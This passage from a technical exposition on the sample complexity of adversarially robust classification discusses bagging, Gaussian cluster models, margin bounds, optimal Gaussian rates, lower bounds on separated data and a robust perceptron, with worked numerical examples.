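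The method draws bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from the training set, trains a classifier on each to minimize the error under attack, and takes a majority vote. For linear classifiers, on the order of d + log(1/δ) bootstrap samples are enough. The majority vote is generally not a linear classifier. If no classifier in the class is perfect under attack, a more elaborate version achieves an error under attack within order √(d/n) · log n of the best classifier's, leaving out the confidence term.

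For linear classifiers under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, bagging helps little. A single linear classifier that makes no training errors under attack has an error of order (d/n) · log(n/d), and bagging removes only the logarithmic factor.

Bagging helps much more when each input has its own permitted perturbations. Consider linear classifiers with two features and a bias. Take 100 examples near the centre of a circle, all with label −1, and place 2^100 points on the circle, one for each subset of the examples. The attacker can move an example to any point whose subset contains it. For any point on the circle, a linear classifier can label that point +1 and everything else −1. Under attack, this classifier is wrong on exactly the examples in that point's subset.

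Every pattern of errors is therefore possible on these 100 examples, although the ordinary VC dimension is 3. A learner that trains on half of the examples can learn a line that is right on all of them and wrong on all the others. But classifiers trained on different bootstrap samples will usually cut off different points of the circle. The attacker can fool each classifier separately, but to fool their majority vote it has to choose a single point, and most of the classifiers are still right at that point. Montasser's proof makes this precise by bounding the share of classifiers that any one perturbed input can fool.

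### Gaussian clusters

These guarantees hold for the worst possible data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a specific distribution instead, in which each class is a Gaussian cluster. An example with label y is

x = yμ + σ · noise,

where the noise has an independent standard normal value for each feature. The mean μ has ℓ2 norm √d, so its typical entry has size 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), which is much larger than 1 in high dimension.

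Without an attack, one example is enough for the classifier w = yx to have an error of at most 1% with high probability. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε up to 1/4, Schmidt and colleagues prove that the average of y_ix_i over n examples works once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. For ε below d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough. They also prove that no learning algorithm, linear or not, can do much better than guessing if n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. For fixed ε, an attack therefore raises the requirement from one example to about √d.

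The robust score of a linear classifier is normally distributed here, with mean ⟨w,μ⟩ − ε‖w‖_1 and standard deviation σ‖w‖_2, so the effect is easy to compute. The table uses typical values for the averaged classifier, with ε = 0.25, σ = 0.5d^(1/4) and every entry of μ equal to 1 or −1.

| Features | σ | Ordinary error, one example | Error under attack, one example | Examples for 1% error under attack |
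|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.004% | 53% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 0.003% | nearly 100% | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 0.003% | nearly 100% | 117 |

The averaged classifier has weights μ_j plus noise of size σ/√n. The noise mostly cancels in ⟨w,μ⟩, which stays close to d, but it adds to ‖w‖_1 in every coordinate. When the noise dominates, ‖w‖_1 is about 0.80dσ/√n, and the average robust score is positive only if n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². This threshold grows with d only because σ² grows like √d, so if σ were fixed, the same number of examples would be enough in any dimension.

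The lower bound has the same source. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw μ from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of μ has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest is about √(2 log d) times that. If the largest is below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every example with label +1 and add it to every example with label −1. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier has an expected error of at least one half. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in real images may be much smaller than in their model, which would make robust classification easier.

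They also study a distribution whose features are always +1 or −1, where each feature agrees with the label's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ and τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough without an attack, but under attack a linear classifier needs at least order ε²d/log d examples. A linear classifier with weights w has an average score of at most 2τ‖w‖_1, and the attack subtracts ε‖w‖_1, so no linear classifier achieves a small error when ε is above 3τ. The lower bound is therefore at most of order √d/log d. A non-linear rule that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε < 1 and still needs only one example. For this distribution, the extra examples are needed only because the classifier is linear, whereas in the Gaussian model every learner needs them.

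### The margin bound on the same clusters

Putting the Gaussian model's parameters into the bound shows that the dimension term does not account for the √d examples in that model, even though the term contains √d for p = 2.

Take w = μ/√d, which has ℓ2 norm 1. Its typical score is √d, with a standard deviation of only σ, and the attack lowers it by at most ε√d. With ε at most 1/4, nearly all robust scores are above a constant times √d, so we can choose γ of order √d. The two parts of the bound on the error rate are then as follows:

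- The attack's term is ε√d/(γ√n), which is of order ε/√n. A constant number of examples makes it small in any dimension.
- The standard part is 2B/(γ√n). The norm B of an example is about σ√d, which is of order d^(3/4), so this part is of order d^(1/4)/√n. Making it small takes order √d examples.

The √d in the margin bound comes from the norm of the data. This factor is the same without an attack, when one example is enough. So although it has the same power of d as the robust sample requirement, it does not explain why an attack increases the number of examples needed.

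In their discussion of margin-based theory, Schmidt and colleagues find a data norm of order d^(3/4) and a margin of at most order √d, and similarly conclude that standard margin bounds cannot show the gap between ordinary and robust learning. They write that the margin bound would require order d^(1/4) examples without an attack, but their formula squares the ratio of norm to margin, which gives √d.

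The constants also differ greatly. With a million features, σ = 15.8 and ε = 0.25, we can take γ = 700. The attack's term then falls below 0.1 with 13 examples, but the standard term needs about 205,000. In the table above, 15 examples are enough for 1% error under attack.

### Optimal rates for Gaussian data

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, study how quickly a learner can approach the best possible error under attack. They allow noise with any unknown covariance and attacks in any norm. Their result depends on an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio ρ, which measures how far apart the two clusters remain after the attacker has moved them towards each other. With independent noise of size σ and an ℓ∞ attack,

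ρ = (2/σ) · ‖(|μ| − ε)_+‖_2.

The attack shrinks every coordinate of the mean towards zero by ε, the same soft thresholding as in the exact formula for the adversarial complexity. The best classifier uses the shrunken mean as its weights, and its error under attack is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ρ/2.

Clusters that are equally easy to separate without an attack can differ greatly in how hard they are to separate under one. In an example from Dan and colleagues, σ = 1, ε = 6/√d and the mean has ℓ2 norm 6. If all the mean's entries are equal, the attack reduces them to zero and no classifier does better than guessing. If the mean has a single non-zero entry, the lowest possible error rate under attack is about one in a billion when d is large.

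The excess error is the amount by which a learner's error under attack exceeds the best possible. For the hardest clusters with a given ρ, Dan and colleagues show that the smallest achievable excess error is of order

e^(−ρ²/8) · d/n,

up to factors that matter little next to the exponential when ρ is large. They prove the lower bound by letting the attacker shift the two clusters towards each other by a fixed amount. The robust problem is then at least as hard as an ordinary problem with the shifted clusters, and the factor d/n is already present in the ordinary rate.

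In this setting, the attack increases the excess error by reducing ρ, not by directly adding a power of d. For σ = 1 and an ℓ2 attack, the excess error increases by a factor of roughly exp(ε‖μ‖_2 − ε²/2). With ‖μ‖_2 = 6 and ε = 1, this is about 245 in any dimension. The factor can still grow with d if the distance between the clusters or the size of the attack does. Dan and colleagues give cases where it grows polynomially or even exponentially.

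The rate applies to learning with many examples. The method that attains it inverts the estimated covariance matrix, which requires more examples than features. The method therefore does not apply to the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues when the number of examples n is near √d, where d is the number of features.

With many examples, the simple average that Schmidt and colleagues use is no longer a good choice, because it converges to μ rather than the shrunken mean. Dan and colleagues simulate this with 50 features, ε = 0.1 and σ = 1. In one case, μ is 1.1 for one feature and 0.1 for the other 49. The best robust classifier uses only the large feature and has an error of 16% under attack. Using μ as the weights gives an error of 20%, which more examples cannot reduce.

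### Separated data

Gaussian clusters always overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, assume instead that some linear classifier makes no errors under attack. They show that for some such distributions, the expected error under attack is at least of order d/n, while the ordinary error of the largest-margin classifier is at most of order 1/n, with no dependence on d.

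The VC dimension already implies that the error is of order d/n for some distributions, but those distributions may be just as hard without an attack. The new result shows that the attack itself can cause the factor d.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the construction uses d line segments, all in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Segment i starts on the i-th axis, 4.5ε√d from the origin, and is 4.5ε√d long. Examples on the lower part of each segment have label −1, and those on the upper part have label +1. An empty gap between the two parts takes up 4/9 of the segment.

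The attacker can move an example along its segment by ε√d, which is 2/9 of the segment's length, by adding ε to every feature or subtracting ε from every feature. A decision boundary that crosses every gap exactly in the middle barely withstands this attack. If the boundary crosses a segment slightly off-centre, the attacker can move some of the examples near the gap to the wrong side of the boundary.

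The gap in each of the d segments has a slightly different centre, so the learner has to locate d centres. Each segment receives about n/d examples. The examples closest to the gap determine its centre only to within a fraction of order d/n of the segment's length, and the error under attack is of the same order. Without an attack, the boundary can cross each gap at any point. The gaps are wide enough that the diameter of the data is less than 32 times the ℓ2 margin in any dimension, so the classical margin bound gives an ordinary error of order 1/n.

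Bhattacharjee and colleagues state the lower bound for every n, but their proof works only when n is large. In the ℓ∞ construction, the centres can vary by only about 1/√d of a segment's length before the attacker's best move changes. The proof therefore gives the d/n bound only when n exceeds order d^(3/2), roughly 22,000 examples for 784 features.

Their proof also covers only learners that output linear classifiers, although the theorem is worded more generally. For ℓ∞ attacks, the same construction works against any learner. If a point lies between two possible centres of a gap, the attacker can move a +1 example there when the lower centre is the true one, and a −1 example there when the upper centre is, so no label for that point is right in both cases. Montasser's rate of d/n for bagging is therefore the best possible for this problem, up to a constant factor.

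### Attack norms, weight norms and the robust margin

The d in this lower bound is the number of directions in which the learner has to place the boundary precisely. It is not the factor d^(1/q) from the complexity bounds, because the lower bound holds for attacks in every ℓr norm with r > 1, including ℓ2 attacks, for which the dimension term of ℓ2-bounded weights does not depend on d.

Limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights does not help either. The theorem excludes ℓ1 attacks but puts no condition on the weights, so it still applies when p = 1. This is consistent with the dimension-free attack term for p = 1, because that term enters the bound on the error rate as εW/(γ√n), which depends on γ. In the construction, examples come arbitrarily close to the edges of the gaps, so even the best classifier has robust scores arbitrarily close to zero. No positive γ keeps the training loss at zero for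 every sample, so γ has to shrink as n grows to keep the loss at zero.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove an upper bound with no explicit d when the robust margin is positive. Their algorithm is a version of the perceptron, which goes through the examples one at a time and adds yx to the weights after every mistake. The robust version first attacks each example, then uses the attacked input for any update.

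Suppose that some w* with ‖w*‖_2 = 1 has robust scores of at least γ, and that no attacked input has an ℓ2 norm above A. Each update raises ⟨w*,w⟩ by at least γ and raises ‖w‖_2² by at most A². After t updates, tγ is therefore at most A√t, so there are never more than A²/γ² updates. If the algorithm stops after a random number of examples, its expected error under attack is at most

A²/(γ²(n + 1)).

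Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this kind of bound independent of the dimension, but under an ℓ∞ attack A can be as large as B + ε√d, which is 29 in the earlier example with 78,400 features. With that value and a robust margin of 0.5, the perceptron's bound guarantees an expected error of at most 10% after about 34,000 examples. The complexity part of the clipped bound for the ramp loss doesn't contain A and falls to 10% at 3,600 examples. But it shrinks like 1/√n, while the perceptron's bound shrinks like 1/n, so reaching 1% takes roughly 360,000 examples for the clipped bound and 340,000 for the perceptron's.
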